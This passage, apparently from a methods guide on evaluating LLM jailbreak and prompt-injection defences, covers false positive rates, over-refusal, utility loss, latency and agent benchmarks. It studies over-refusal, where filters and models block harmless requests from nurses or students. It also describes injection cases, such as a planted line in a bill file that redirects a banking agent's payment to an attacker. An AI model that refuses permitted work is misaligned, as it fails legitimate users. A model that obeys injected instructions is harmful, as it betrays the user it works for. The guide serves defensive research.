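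3. Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each pair, along with the agreement between the human labellers. With separate samples, researchers can also estimate the true rate directly. If the judge flags 12% of outputs and people confirm 40% of those, and if they find successes in 1% of the unflagged outputs, the true rate is 0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 1% = 5.7%. This doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors on other systems. The unflagged sample has to be reasonably large, though, because one success among 25 unflagged outputs would add 3.5 points.

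4. Keep every output with its original request, its attack prompt, and the judge's version, instructions and input. Another team can then apply a different judge, which may reverse a conclusion, as happened with RPO. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough.

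## Measuring what a defence costs legitimate users

Most people who use a deployed model are not attacking it. A defence can refuse their requests, give them worse answers, or make them wait longer and pay more. To measure these effects, researchers run the defended and undefended systems on the same harmless requests, with no attack, and compare the results.

### Wrongful blocking

The false positive rate (FPR) is

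FPR = harmless requests blocked or flagged ÷ harmless requests sent.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests for any reason, so it includes refusals by the model itself. The part that a defence adds is

added over-refusal = refusal rate with the defence − refusal rate without it,

with both rates measured on harmless requests. If a filter blocks 4% of harmless requests and the model would have refused a quarter of those anyway, the FPR is 4%, but the defence adds only three points of over-refusal.

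Some systems send flagged requests to a second, more careful check instead of refusing them immediately, so a high FPR in the first check adds computing time but may not affect users. Studies should therefore report the FPR of the whole defended system and of each detector.

Most detectors give each request a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold. One fair way to compare detectors is to fix the refusal rate and compare security. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set two systems to refuse 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then counted how often human attackers got past each one.

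### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

An FPR of 1% sounds low, but attacks are usually much rarer than harmless requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and has an FPR of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. The detector flags

attacks: 95% × 100 = 95

harmless requests: 1% × 99,900 = 999.

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests are attacks, or 8.7%. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are attacks and *d* is the detection rate,

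share of flagged requests that are attacks = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Even if the detector caught every attack, the share would rise only to 9.1%. Lowering the false positive rate raises it much more.

| FPR | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

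Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. On such a benchmark, about 99% of the requests flagged by the detector with an FPR of 1% would be attacks. A company that relied on this figure might suspend every flagged account, and on its real traffic more than nine in ten of the suspensions would be mistakes. Benchmarks should therefore report the detection rate and FPR separately, so that operators can recalculate this figure for their own share of attacks.

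The FPR per request also understates how many people a filter affects. If errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless requests through a filter with an FPR of 1% would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. With an FPR of 0.05%, the chance would be about 5%. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that blocks one question about poisons will probably block the next. Some users may therefore be blocked so often that they can't get their work done, while others never notice the filter.

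### Ordinary requests and requests that look dangerous

A good test set for wrongful blocking needs ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. The ordinary requests show how the defence affects most users, while the dangerous-looking ones show whether it blocks harmless requests just because they contain alarming words.

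Suppose that a filter blocks 0.1% of ordinary requests and 30% of harmless requests that look dangerous, which make up 1% of harmless traffic. The overall FPR is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%.

A study that tested only ordinary requests would report that 0.1% were wrongly blocked, and a study that tested only dangerous-looking ones would report 30%. Both figures would be correct, but neither would show that three quarters of the wrongly blocked requests come from the 1% of traffic that looks dangerous. Those requests are likely to come from nurses, chemistry students, crime writers and security staff. To calculate the overall rate, an operator also has to estimate how common such requests are on its own service.

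XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, tests for over-refusal. Hong and colleagues describe it as a set of safe prompts and contrasting unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones alone. Zhang and colleagues' newer test also pairs harmless and harmful requests, in both plain and disguised text.

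A defence against one kind of harm needs to be tested on harmless requests that resemble that harm. For filters against chemical weapons, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Permitted topics include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry, while forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. They used the list to generate training examples, and report that naming permitted topics is essential for limiting over-refusal. Other researchers could write test questions from a similar list, as long as they kept those questions out of the filter's training data.

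Ordinary requests are easier to find, but each source has drawbacks. A developer's own traffic is the most realistic, but outsiders can't use it. Public conversation logs contain some harmful requests, so a system's refusal rate on them is not exactly its false positive rate. Hong and colleagues have released over a million harmless prompts from 14 sources, but some of those sources are synthetic training data, which may differ from what real users ask. A study needs more requests from each source if it has to detect smaller differences.

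### Testing the quality of answers

A defence can make answers worse without refusing anything, so studies also need tasks whose answers researchers can score. Hong and colleagues drew their 300 harmless tasks from four public tests. Two are multiple-choice, with 50 questions from each: MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The other two require written answers, with 100 prompts from each. FollowBench prompts set several conditions, and the score is the share that the answer meets. IFEval prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

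The table shows results for the five defences run on hosted models. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 26.5% and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 89.2%. The last four columns give changes in percentage points.

| Defence | Defended ASR | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice refusals | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 2.7% | −60.6 | +68.0 | −71.5 | −54.1 |
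| Back-translation | 4.6% | −78.5 | +5.3 | −51.9 | −60.0 |
| Input filter | 9.9% | −69.0 | +15.0 | −86.1 | −62.6 |
| JailGuard | 16.5% | −18.2 | +20.0 | −30.8 | −12.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 22.8% | −2.8 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −9.7 |

The three defences that stopped the most attacks also did the most damage to ordinary tasks, but two of them are the crude baseline filters rather than trained classifiers. The output filter blocks any answer that lacks a refusal phrase or contains one of ten words, including "virus", "dangerous" and "illegal", so it would block a good answer about flu vaccines or parking law.

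### Separating refusals from worse answers

The table also makes it possible to estimate how much of the lost accuracy came from refusals. If refused questions were no easier or harder than the rest, and the models refused almost none without a defence, refusals alone would lower accuracy by

extra refusals × accuracy without the defence.

For the output filter, this is 68.0% × 89.2% = 60.7 points, almost exactly the 60.6-point drop in accuracy. For JailGuard, which sends altered copies of the prompt and checks whether the replies diverge, it is 17.8 of the 18.2 points lost. These two defences seem to have lowered accuracy almost entirely by blocking questions.

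Back-translation lowered accuracy by 78.5 points, and refusals explain only 4.7 of them. In this defence, a second model reads the target's answer and guesses what the prompt was, which can reveal the purpose of a disguised request. Hong and colleagues list a setting that returns a transformed response instead of the original answer. If it was on, it would explain the loss, because an exam question can't be reconstructed from the answer "B". Accuracy fell to about 11%, well below chance for four options, so the replies probably didn't address the question. The same problem would lower the ASR, because a reply to the wrong question rarely helps an attacker.

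For the input filter, refusals account for about 13 of the 69 points. When this filter blocks a prompt, it sends the model only the word "[REDACTED]" instead. The model might then ask what the user wants to know, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

This calculation doesn't work as well for the written tasks, where refusals were probably undercounted. The output filter can only pass an answer unchanged or replace it with a fixed refusal, so it can't lower a score by more points than the percentage of answers it replaces. It lowered scores on FollowBench and IFEval by an average of about 63 points, but the measured refusal rate rose by only 29.5 points. The model that counted refusals therefore probably missed more than half of the replaced answers. Refusal counts need checking by hand for the same reason harm labels do. For filters, the program's own log would be more reliable than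 a judge.

### Why multiple-choice tests are not enough

On the five open models, SmoothLLM raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered the FollowBench score by 13. The rise is only seven of the 500 answers, which is too small to mean much. SmoothLLM altered 10% of the text in each copy of a prompt. A model can often still recognise the right option in a damaged question, but it is more likely to miss a condition about length, format or tone when the prompt contains several, which would explain the lower FollowBench score.

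The pattern was similar for PrimeGuard, which estimates the risk of a request and then selects how the model should handle it. On the open models, it cut the ASR from 37.9% to 6.9% and lowered multiple-choice scores by only four points, the best combination in the study. But scores fell by 11.7 points on FollowBench and 9.9 on IFEval, more than twice the drop that a multiple-choice test alone would have shown. RPO, the optimised safety text, lowered scores by about two points on both the multiple-choice questions and FollowBench, but by seven on IFEval.

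Some defences barely affect legitimate users because they have little effect on anything, including attacks. The perplexity filter and GradSafe changed both written scores by less than one point, but they lowered the ASR by only 2.7 and 1.3 points.

Xu and colleagues measured the utility of Llama-3-8B with questions on logic, several kinds of mathematics and American football. The SelfReminder prompt, Hidden State Guard and LlamaGuard (a separate model that classifies requests) had little or no effect. CircuitBreaker, which trains the target model further, caused a small loss. Aligner caused larger losses because it rewrites every answer and sometimes spoils a correct one.

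As Xu and colleagues explain, filters preserve utility because they don't change the answers to prompts that pass, but they can still block harmless prompts. A calculus problem is very unlikely to trigger a filter for dangerous content, so these tests measure the quality of answers but not how often the filters would block a question about medicine or computer security. Measuring wrongful blocking requires a separate test alongside them.

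### Time, tokens, memory and training

Xu and colleagues define overhead as the difference between running the system with and without a defence:

extra latency = time with the defence − time without it

extra tokens = tokens with the defence − tokens without it

extra memory = memory with the defence − memory without it.

Latency is how long a user waits. The number of tokens gives only a rough idea of the computation required, because a small guard model uses much less computation per token than a large target model. Memory determines what hardware the operator needs.

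Training a defence is a separate cost, which the operator pays before the first request. If training costs $5,000, it adds 0.05 cents per request over ten million requests, but 50 cents per request over 10,000. The operator has to pay again for each new model, and often for each new version of a model.

| Defence | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitBreaker | 0 | 0 MB | 0.21 s |
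| SelfReminder | 87 | 0 MB | 1.36 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5,904 MB | 3.23 s |
| LlamaGuard | 636 | 15,317 MB | 0.82 s |
| Aligner | 2,279 | 5,904 MB | 29.68 s |

These results from Xu and colleagues clearly show that Aligner is slow, which makes sense because it rewrites the answer. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. CircuitBreaker changes the model's weights and adds no step, so its 0.21 seconds must come from longer replies or variation between runs. SelfReminder only adds a short text to the prompt, but it appears slower than LlamaGuard, which runs an extra model.

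Xu and colleagues attribute Hidden State Guard's lower memory use to its smaller model, which has seven billion weights. But at the usual two bytes per weight, such a model needs about 14,000 MB. It probably ran in a compressed form that LlamaGuard did not use. If so, part of the difference in memory use comes from compression. The token counts in the text also differ from those in the table. According to the text, SelfReminder adds fewer than 50 tokens per round and Aligner often exceeds 4,000. The text and table could both be correct if the table averages over requests with different numbers of rounds, but a reader can't tell whether it does.

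### What distorts a latency measurement

A guard that blocks requests early can seem to make a system faster. Suppose that a guard takes 0.5 seconds and the model takes ten seconds to answer. If half of the test requests are attacks and the guard blocks them all, the average time is

0.5 + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5 seconds,

compared with ten seconds without the guard. But every legitimate user waits half a second longer. Early blocking may explain why LlamaGuard looks faster than SelfReminder. Researchers should measure latency on harmless requests that both systems answer, and record the length of the answers, since a defence that makes replies shorter also makes them quicker.

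The order of the runs can favour either system. The first requests after a program starts are often slow because the model is still loading. If the undefended system runs first, these slow requests make the defence appear to add less delay than it does. The second system may also benefit from work that the server saved during the first run. Researchers can discard the first few requests, clear any saved work, and alternate between the two systems.

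Differences in hardware can affect running time more than differences between defences. Hong and colleagues report 5.6 seconds per run for the input filter, which only searches for words and phrases, and 1.2 seconds for the perplexity filter, which has the model write five answers. The input filter can't need more computation. The difference probably comes from the models and servers, because they tested the perplexity filter only on the open models and the input filter on the hosted ones as well, and they give a single time for each defence. They also don't report a time for the undefended system, so readers can't calculate the overhead.

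Waiting time also depends on batching, which means processing several prompts together. In the same study, SmoothLLM took 104.4 seconds with ten copies of each prompt and JailGuard took 79.9 seconds with eight, or about ten seconds per copy in both cases. This suggests that the copies ran one after another. A server that batched them might return an answer in little more than the time for one copy, although the total computation would stay about the same. On a busy server, the extra copies would also slow down other users' requests. A fair comparison therefore uses the same hardware, number of simultaneous requests and batching for every defence, and reports computation separately from waiting time.

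An average doesn't show how much the delay varies between requests. Suppose a quick check adds 0.1 seconds to every request, and one request in ten also gets a second check that takes two seconds. The mean delay is 0.3 seconds, but the median is 0.1 seconds and one request in ten is delayed by 2.1 seconds. Studies need to report both the median, which describes a typical request, and the 95th or 99th percentile, which only the slowest 5% or 1% of requests exceed. An operator might accept the median delay but reject the slow cases, especially if they mainly affect users whose harmless questions look dangerous.

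Evaluations should also report the time to the first word separately from the total time, because most chatbots show an answer while they are writing it and users notice when it starts. Suppose the first word normally appears after half a second and the last after ten seconds. An output filter that has to read the complete answer may add only 0.3 seconds to the total, but the user sees nothing for 10.3 seconds. Sharma and colleagues avoided this delay with an output classifier that updates its score after each token and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

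### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers are useful examples because they report security, refusals and compute use together. In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output as it is generated. Sharma and colleagues trained both on synthetic examples generated from their list of permitted and forbidden topics.

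Adding the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate from 14% to more than 95% on a set of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

The paper's best-known security result comes from an earlier prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The researchers designed this prototype mainly for security, and it refused far more requests than the later version. The result of the human tests and the figure of 0.38 points therefore can't be combined into a claim about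 one system.

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a long input, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, then reduced the computation required in two steps. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

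| System | Serious jailbreaks per million attack queries | Computing cost, with the single classifier as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 18.7 | About 0.67 |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 8.8 | 1 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 8.8 | 0.19 |
| Final system, with a probe as the first check | Lowest of the four | Less than 0.025 |

The first row is based on 13 jailbreaks and the second on two, so the difference between them is uncertain. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't expect that to matter much. They changed the questions and the rewards for the third system, and expert attackers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it.

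The third system shows how a high FPR in one part can be harmless. Its first classifier costs about a third as much as the second, checks every request, and sends about 10% of them on. If the second classifier costs one unit per request, the average cost is

1/3 + (10% × 1) = 0.43 units,

of which the first classifier accounts for 77%, as the paper reports. A filter that refused 10% of requests would be unusable, but here most of the flagged requests pass the second check and the user gets an answer. The two-stage design didn't produce the whole saving, however. The newer second classifier was already three times cheaper than the old one by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the first stage.

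The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe, which uses signals the target model has already computed while generating its response. The first check therefore adds almost no computation, but the probe requires white-box access to the model.

In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system, but the earlier paper gives 0.38 percentage points as the increase in refusals. That increase leaves out any flagged requests that Claude would have refused anyway, so the old system flagged at least 0.38% of requests. If the traffic was similar, the improvement is at least as large as they claim.

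If nearly all traffic is harmless, a flag rate of 0.05% also means the FPR can't be much above 0.05%, and it is lower if some of the flagged requests were real attacks. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and attacks of this kind must be rarer than the one in 1,000 in the earlier example. At that rate, a detector that caught 95% of them would flag 0.095% of traffic from attacks alone, which is more than the 0.05% observed.

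The cost figure is harder to use. A 40-fold saving sounds enormous, but the comparison is with the single classifier, the most expensive of Anthropic's own designs. An operator needs to know the extra cost compared with no defence. If the 23.7% from 2025 also applied to the first system in the table, the final one would add roughly

23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%.

This is only a rough estimate, because the classifiers and the guarded models changed between the two papers.

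Both refusal figures also come from Anthropic's private traffic, so outsiders can't check them. They are averages over all kinds of users, and most requests to a chatbot have nothing to do with chemistry or biology. If requests about these subjects made up 0.5% of the traffic and received all the flags, the system would flag 10% of them. A separate false positive rate for harmless chemistry and biology questions would show whether the people most likely to need those answers can still get them.

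## Measuring attacks on models that use tools

A language model that can send emails, edit files or make payments, which researchers call an agent, can do harm without writing harmful text. A successful prompt injection against an agent usually changes something outside the model, such as by sending the attacker a message, and a program can often check for that change. The user usually doesn't know about the attack and still wants the original task done.

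### Checking the result by program

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that much of the later work uses. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. The 2024 version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Each user task meets every goal in its own environment, which gives

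(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 attacked cases.

In *AgentDojo*, each user task and attacker's goal has a short program that inspects the simulated accounts, inboxes and files after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to a model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Programs also apply the same standard to every model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used *AgentDojo*'s programs to score all 13 of its models, which came from six providers.

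A program that checks whether an attack succeeded can detect only the outcomes it was written to detect. One of the travel goals is to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the attack success rate (ASR) for this goal was 0%, but it often did one of the two. If it sent only the email, the benchmark recorded a failed attack even though the user's data had leaked. Other attacks change only what the agent tells the user, such as which hotel it recommends, and leave no altered file or payment to check.

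### One bill, three measures

Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- Utility without attack is benign utility, measured as the share of user tasks that the agent completes.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- The ASR is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay an electricity bill saved in a file. Researchers run the task ten times and the agent pays the bill nine times, so its utility without attack is 90%. They then add a line to the file with an instruction to send money to an attacker's account, and run the task ten more times.

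| What the agent does | Runs | User's task | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only the bill | 5 | Done | Failed |
| Pays the bill and the attacker | 1 | Done, with a side effect | Achieved |
| Pays only the attacker | 2 | Not done | Achieved |
| Pays nobody | 2 | Not done | Failed |

The ASR is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. Utility under attack is 50% or 60%, depending on whether the run with two payments counts as completed. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed only if there are no harmful side effects, which gives 50%. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) considers only whether the agent completed the user's task, which gives 60%. A study should state which definition it uses.

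Now suppose a defence always detects the added line and then stops the agent. The ASR falls to 0% and utility without attack stays at 90%, but utility under attack is also 0%. The attacker can't steal any money but can still prevent the user from paying the bill.

### What goes wrong when a measure is missing

*AgentDyn* has 60 user tasks and 560 attacked cases, covering shopping, code projects on GitHub and daily life. These are some of its results for GPT-4o.

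| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request) | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (discards any tool result that it flags) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT (plans first, then checks departures from the plan) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL (turns the request into a fixed program first) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

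CaMeL has the lowest ASR of the defences, but the agent completed no tasks with it. Utility is highest with the sandwich defence, though almost a third of attacks still succeed. PromptGuard 2 seems harmless to users when there is no attack, but during an attack it removes information that the task needs along with the injection.

CaMeL had achieved a near-zero ASR and high utility on *AgentDojo*. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Only six of the 97 tasks in *AgentDojo* require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, while all 60 in *AgentDyn* do. Every *AgentDyn* task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. A defence that fixes the plan in advance, or ignores all outside instructions, will fail these tasks. Real work presumably includes both kinds of task, so neither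 benchmark alone measures how much utility an operator would lose.

An agent can also have a low ASR because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably for this reason. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes checking for this by giving the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can complete only half of the goals, an ASR of 20% means that attacks succeeded for about 40% of the goals it could complete.

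### An ASR of zero from a model that can't call tools

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. ASIDE changes the model's internal representation of outside text to help it separate instructions from data. With ASIDE, the model consistently failed to produce usable tool calls. The table includes results from WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses Reddit and GitLab pages that contain injections.

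| Benchmark | Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 66.3% | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| AgentDojo | ASIDE | 9.5% | 10.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 58.3% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| AgentDyn | ASIDE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WASP | None | 56.2% | 49.3% | 10.2% |
| WASP | ASIDE | 15.7% | 1.0% | 0% |

The attack success rate of 0% is not evidence of security, because an agent that can't use its tools can't use them for an attacker either. On *AgentDojo*, a study could report that attacks no longer reduced utility, since utility rose by about a point under attack. The problem is clear only from the results without attacks, where the agent completed nine of 95 tasks.

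This result doesn't show that ASIDE would break other models, because Shilov and colleagues had to adapt it to this one. But they tried several versions, and three of the researchers had helped develop ASIDE, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

### A defence whose effect on utility changes sign

Shilov and colleagues' defence, HoS, adjusts how strongly each part of the model attends to outside text. They compared it with Meta SecAlign on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Meta SecAlign is based on.

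| Benchmark and measure | No defence | Meta SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility without attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDojo, ASR | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn, utility without attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn, utility under attack | 30.9% | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| AgentDyn, ASR | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

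Without an attack, HoS raised utility by 4.8 percentage points on *AgentDojo* and lowered it by 15.4 points on *AgentDyn*. The rise is only four or five tasks and could be due to chance, while the fall is about nine tasks out of 60. Tests on *AgentDojo* alone would not have shown any loss of utility.

The helpful instructions in *AgentDyn* probably explain part of the fall, because HoS treated everything a tool returned as untrusted. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that such strict separation suits only material that the agent should treat purely as data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Meta SecAlign gained utility on both benchmarks even though its training also teaches the model to ignore instructions in outside text.

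The size of an effect also depends on the set-up. On *AgentDyn*, Li and colleagues measured a utility without attack of 10.0% for the same Llama model and 55.0% for Meta SecAlign. The defence appears to add 45 points in their study and eight in *Heads of Security*. Neither paper explains the gap, but details such as the format of tool calls and the limits on length could matter a great deal. Shilov and colleagues stopped any run that exceeded 12,288 tokens and counted both the user's task and the attacker's goal as failures, which makes a model that writes at length look less useful but safer.

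Utility with and without an attack can differ for reasons unrelated to the attack. Banking tasks make up 16% of the user tasks in the 2024 version of *AgentDojo* but 23% of the attacked cases, so an agent that is especially good at banking gets a higher score under attack even if the attacks have no effect. WASP measures utility without an attack on 37 tasks and utility under attack on a separate set of 84 cases. Meta SecAlign completed 62.7% of the tasks without an attack and 79.8% under attack. Attacks are unlikely to have helped, so the user tasks in the attacked set are probably easier. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same user tasks, with the same weights, for both measures.

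### Ignoring an instruction or losing the text

If a letter contains the sentence "Please reply by Friday", a translation system should translate that sentence, not obey it or leave it out. Leaving it out doesn't raise the attack success rate (ASR), so the usual measures don't detect this mistake. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with 1,168 examples in which models had to translate or edit a text, or list or count the things it named.

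In one example, the model has to list every university in a document, and the researchers have inserted a question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the inserted question. If its list includes Stanford, it has processed the question as part of the text, and if the list contains only the other universities, it has ignored the question. The two main measures are

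security = 100% − share of outputs that follow the inserted question

fidelity = 100% − share of outputs that ignore it.

None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.8% on security and 96.5% on fidelity, while the version with Meta SecAlign's training scored 99.3% and 71.0%.

A weakness of the fidelity measure is that it penalises only outputs that ignore the inserted question. Refusals and off-topic replies count as neither processing nor ignoring it, so a program that refused every request would score 100% on both measures. Undefended Llama scored 96.5% for fidelity, although only 57.1% of its outputs correctly processed the question as text. Meta SecAlign's training raised this share to 70.1%, an overall improvement, but it also raised the share of outputs that ignored the question from 3.5% to 29.0%.

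The same problem affects comparisons between defences. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where an output can both follow a question and process it.

| Defence | Followed | Ignored | Processed as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Meta SecAlign's training | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens (adds specially trained tokens to the prompt) | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |

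Meta SecAlign's training and DefensiveTokens give almost the same security, but DefensiveTokens loses the inserted text twice as often. ASIDE has slightly higher fidelity than Meta SecAlign's training but processed far fewer questions correctly. The most informative single figure is the share of outputs in which the model processes the inserted text without following it, which Hermon and colleagues call safe processing.

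Another evaluation used 252 tool-use scenarios. Meta SecAlign's training raised Llama-3.3-70B's security from 72.2% to 98.0% but lowered its fidelity from 44.0% to 31.7%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all had 100% security and fidelity between 53% and 73%, so they did better on both measures than Llama did with or without the training. All the inserted questions were fixed in advance, so the results may not hold for adaptive attacks.

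How readily a system should drop suspicious text depends on the cost of each mistake. Hermon and colleagues show that dropping a passage is the better choice if

probability of an attack > cost of losing text ÷ (cost of losing text + cost of a hijack).

For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might be 99 times as bad as losing a harmless passage. The agent should then drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service, losing harmless text might be four times as bad as a hijack, so the service should drop a passage only if the chance of an attack is above 80%.

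### SecPO: lower ASR with little measured loss

Meta SecAlign was trained on pairs of answers to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to a simple injected request. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changes this method in two ways. It trains on much stronger injections, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example. It also changes the reference that keeps the model from drifting too far during training. Meta SecAlign's reference is how the undefended model responds to the text with the injection, which is often wrong, so SecPO instead uses how that model responds to the same text without the injection.

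The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that the researchers trained with each method.

| Benchmark and measure | No added training | Meta SecAlign's method | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility without attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo, ASR, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, ASR, adaptive attack, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDyn, utility without attack | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
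| AgentDyn, ASR, fixed attack | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| DTaP, utility under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| DTaP, ASR, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The strongest evidence for SecPO comes from the adaptive attack on *AgentDojo*, which succeeded in seven of 80 cases against SecPO and 63 against Meta SecAlign's method. Three adaptive attacks on simpler text tasks, including PISmith, succeeded at most 13.3% of the time. SecPO's training used a different search method from all of these attacks. Average utility on six tests of instruction-following, science and maths was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after it.

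This is good evidence that training can lower the ASR with little loss on ordinary tasks. But Chen and colleagues report utility under attack only for DTaP, a set of 1,838 attacked cases in 12 areas of work. All their *AgentDojo* runs used the sandwich defence, even those without added training, so they don't show how well SecPO works there by itself.

SecPO may also make models leave out text. It trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the injection. That is right for most tasks, but in a translation it means omitting a sentence. The utility tests don't focus on tasks that require copying or translating every sentence, so they could easily miss this. More training might solve the problem. Hermon and colleagues further trained an 8B model that already had Meta SecAlign's defence, teaching it to prefer processing inserted text over ignoring it. On editing tasks held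 out of this training, the share of inserted questions that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still followed fewer than 1% of the inserted questions.

### Jailbreaks and injections in one benchmark

Many agents face both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and one guard may have to stop both. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard for agents against injection on *AgentDojo* and *AgentDyn*, and separately on AgentHarm, which contains harmful user requests. A shared report format makes sense for such a guard because, in both cases, readers need the full configuration, the attacker's access and budget, and the utility without attack. Putting the results side by side also shows whether a change that helps against injection makes jailbreaks easier.

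A shared score is harder to justify, because the right response depends on who made the harmful request. Refusing the whole task is a success when a user asks an agent to commit fraud, but it lets down an innocent user when a third party has planted the request in a web page. Utility under attack has no clear meaning for AgentHarm, where the user is the attacker and there is no legitimate task to finish. Some defences also address only one of the problems. Chen and colleagues assume that the user is honest and exclude jailbreaks, so a combined score would partly measure SecPO on something it doesn't try to do.

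Averaging ASR across jailbreaks and injections can also hide the result an operator needs. Suppose one system has an ASR of 2% for jailbreaks and 40% for injections, and another has 21% for both. Both average 21%, but the first is the better choice for a public chatbot with no tools or outside material, and the second is better for an assistant that reads email for a company's own staff.

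## Comparing results across models with enough data

A claim that a defence works "across models" needs results from several models and enough requests per model to tell a real difference from chance.

### One defence on two models

SelfReminder cut Flip's successes on Llama-3-8B from 39 in 200 requests to about four but had no effect on Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues found that SelfReminder worked better on Llama than on Mistral against all 13 attacks they tested. They suggest that how well a safety reminder works depends on the model's own safety training, which is probably weaker in Mistral.

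LlamaGuard shows no such consistent pattern. It cut CipherChat's success rate by 90% on Mistral and 22% on Llama, but ActorBreaker's by 21% on Mistral and 52% on Llama. It did better on Mistral against eight attacks and on Llama against five. The guard is the same program for both models, so the differences may come from the prompts, which several of these attacks adapt to the target model.

Averaging each defence's relative reductions over the 13 attacks gives these results.

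| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
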